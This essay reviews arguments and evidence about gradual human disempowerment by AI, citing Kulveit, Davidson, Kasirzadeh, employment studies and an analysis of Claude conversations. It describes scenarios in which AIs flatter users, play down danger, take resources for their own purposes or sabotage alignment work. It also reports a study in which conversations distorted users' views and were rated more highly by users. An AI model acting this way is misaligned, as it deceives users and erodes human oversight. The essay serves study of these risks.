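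David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, answered with historical examples in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet they mostly missed out on the enormous new wealth that industry created. Kings once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads. Owners can keep their titles while what they own matters less and less. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the power that kings and landowners lost went to other people, who could own property and wanted to. Davidson sees no competitive pressure for AIs to own capital, since an owner can let an AI invest unsupervised and still keep the profits, but this holds only as long as the AI works in the owner's interest.

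When others suggest that aligned AI could advise us, Kulveit asks whose AI it would be. A powerful company or a government will probably have made it, and weaker AIs will already have changed that institution's incentives by then. He also complains of a "shell game" in which people who worry about jobs trust the state to redistribute money, people who worry about the state trust culture and democratic institutions to restrain it, and people who worry about culture hope for an economic or political solution. All of these safeguards rely partly on people being useful, so they could weaken together. His reply is convincing for ordinary citizens but less so for a president or a chief executive, who could demand a truthful adviser and get one.

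Even good advice could leave a person dependent. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines a disempowerment index as follows:

disempowerment = what the person could have achieved alone at the start − what they can now expect to achieve

The index is what a person could have achieved alone minus what they expect to achieve with the adviser, both measured by their original goals. Suppose someone could have achieved 60 alone. If bad advice leaves them expecting 45, the index is 15. If good advice leaves them expecting 80, the index is −20, which means the adviser has empowered them. But after years of relying on the adviser, they might manage only 40 without it. The model leaves out the possibility that the adviser changes what the person wants, which would also be a concern for Christiano's manipulated investors.

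Davidson's other main objection is that a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI's help. If adoption is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, people would have more elections in which to act. Christiano thought popular movements for reform might arise but would mostly aim at the wrong things.

Davidson gives a stronger reply when he tries to build the best case for the other side. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. Customers prefer AIs that flatter them and play down the danger, and they come to believe that it is fine for AIs to use a growing share of resources for their own purposes. Some people insist on truthful AI, but they tend to start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. The evidence is available throughout, but most people don't want to hear it. This scenario requires AI to stay slightly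 misaligned for years. Davidson doubts it would, because millions of AIs would be working on alignment and would probably either solve it or turn out to be sabotaging the work.

The word "gradual" may also mislead. Another reader of Kulveit's post thought the process could take between a few months and several years, so it might start and finish between two elections.

### Disruptions that add up

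People could lose influence while everything appeared to work, but Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, is concerned with a society that stops working. She calls an existential risk "decisive" if it would come from an abrupt event, typically caused by a superintelligence. In an "accumulative" risk, smaller harms from AI weaken society over a long period until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. AI ethics researchers already study these smaller harms, which include misinformation, surveillance and loss of privacy.

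Her example takes place in 2035. Forged videos have made it nearly impossible to tell what is real, and people under constant surveillance have learned to keep their opinions to themselves. Criminals use hacked household devices to attack infrastructure. Complicated investments designed with AI have made markets fragile. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

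The earlier damage matters because it can make a society less able to recover from a later shock. Suppose five things help a society recover from a huge blackout: emergency power, working banks, news that people believe, an effective police force and help from abroad. If each has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others, all five fail once in 100,000 blackouts. If years of disruption raise each chance to 50%, all five fail about once in 32, which makes total failure about 3,000 times as likely after the same blackout.

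Kasirzadeh acknowledges that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Connectedness helps explain why a collapse might spread worldwide, but not why the survivors would never rebuild, and the pandemic is also an example of recovery. In the Sienickis' formula, Q is humanity's chance of recovering from a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh gives good reasons to expect more catastrophes, but few to think that Q is low. She sees no reason to consider accumulative risk less likely than decisive risk, and proposes computer simulations to test the idea.

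Kasirzadeh and Kulveit describe different dangers. Kulveit's gradual disempowerment is a transfer of control from people to AI, and it could happen in a booming economy with no blackouts. Reliable AI would even speed it up, because people hand more work to systems that perform well. Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk is a decline in resilience followed by a trigger, and people could remain fully in charge of a society too fragile to survive the next shock. Backup generators would help in Kasirzadeh's blackout scenario but would not restore lost political influence.

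*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists the two as separate risks that rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the other. Christiano's "bang" has elements of both, since AIs already have much of the control when a shock sets off the collapse.

### Whether it takes superintelligence

None of these scenarios requires a sudden jump in capabilities. Kasirzadeh's scenario requires the least capable AI, and many of its elements already exist in a milder form. Gradual disempowerment could begin with AI that does only some jobs, but those who warn of it usually have much stronger systems in mind. Duvenaud's interview is about AI that can do all the work a person can. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects the process to unfold as AGI develops into superintelligence, and calls it the baseline outcome if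 nothing more dramatic goes wrong first.

People keep some leverage as long as they are essential to anything important. If machines handle 99 of the 100 steps in supplying electricity and engineers handle the last one, the engineers can still turn off the supply. But only those few engineers have this leverage, and the rest of the population has already lost its own. The engineers lose theirs when machines can do the last step too. This would take roughly human-level AI and capable robots, both in wide use, but not superintelligence.

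A loss of influence can be temporary. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish how much influence people have now from how likely they are to regain it. For example, people living under a dictator may have almost no influence but regain it ten years later.

Human influence can become harder to recover even if AI stops improving. Suppose a country lets AI take over medicine and stops training doctors. After ten years, it would still have plenty of experienced doctors to teach new ones. After fifty years, it would have almost none. Citizens might well vote against returning medicine to human doctors at that point, because they would have to accept much worse care for a long time.

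An AI far better than people at nearly everything would add a different obstacle to taking back control, because people could no longer judge its advice about whether to do so, or tell whether it was obstructing them. So the loss of influence could begin with AI well below superintelligence, but it would probably become irreversible only after decades of dependence on weaker AI, or once AI exceeded people at nearly everything.

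### Jobs and conversations

The job market offers the most concrete evidence so far. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported a November estimate that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from people employers never hired, and the researchers behind the estimate named AI as a possible cause. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among the new graduates most exposed to AI. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries.

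These findings fit the first step of Kulveit's argument. They also suggest why people might be slow to react, since when a job is never created, there is no dismissed worker to protest. But 1.5 million is only about 1% of American jobs, and AI may not be the main reason they are missing. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, and many companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. In April 2023, only five months after ChatGPT came out, few employers had reorganised their work around AI.

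Even if AI caused the whole gap, that would show a loss of jobs, and people can lose jobs without losing influence. The United States lost more than five million manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2010, and politicians of both parties have competed for those workers' votes ever since. Kulveit predicts that governments and companies will give people less attention as they come to need them less, and employment figures don't measure that attention.

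*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs of disempowerment, meaning that the AI might distort a user's view of reality or lead them to judgements and actions that were not really their own. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. At a rate of one in a thousand, a service handling 100 million conversations a day would still have 100,000 severe cases daily. Users tended to rate conversations with these signs more highly, so a company that trained its AI to please users could make the problem worse.

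The study measured the potential for harm and did not track what happened to people afterward. The paper acknowledges that taking an AI's advice isn't disempowering in itself, and it treats gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural than the kind it studied. But it suggests how one could lead to the other. Teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work reflected human values less well, and these teams would then do more and more of the important work.

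*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) explains why better evidence will be hard to get. A slow harm has no single event to draw attention. Causes are hard to separate, since a person who grows lonelier while using a chatbot may be using it because they are lonely. Researchers also have to decide what to measure, for how long and in whom. Li and colleagues say these difficulties don't show that the harm is absent, but caution that a change in a user doesn't prove harm. Some studies have found that AI companions make people feel less lonely for a time.

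*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that gradual disempowerment still has no clear formal definition, even for military systems alone, and that people might not detect it until they had given up their authority. One priority it takes from Kulveit and colleagues is learning to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. Employment figures would not show the difference between a lawyer who wins twice as many cases with AI and one who signs whatever the AI drafts.

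Researchers could test the argument more directly by checking whether the tax example plays out in real countries. They could examine whether governments come to depend less on wage taxes, whether those governments then respond less to ordinary voters, and whether people who try to reverse a decision to automate succeed. The 2026 employment figures measure an earlier step than any of these.
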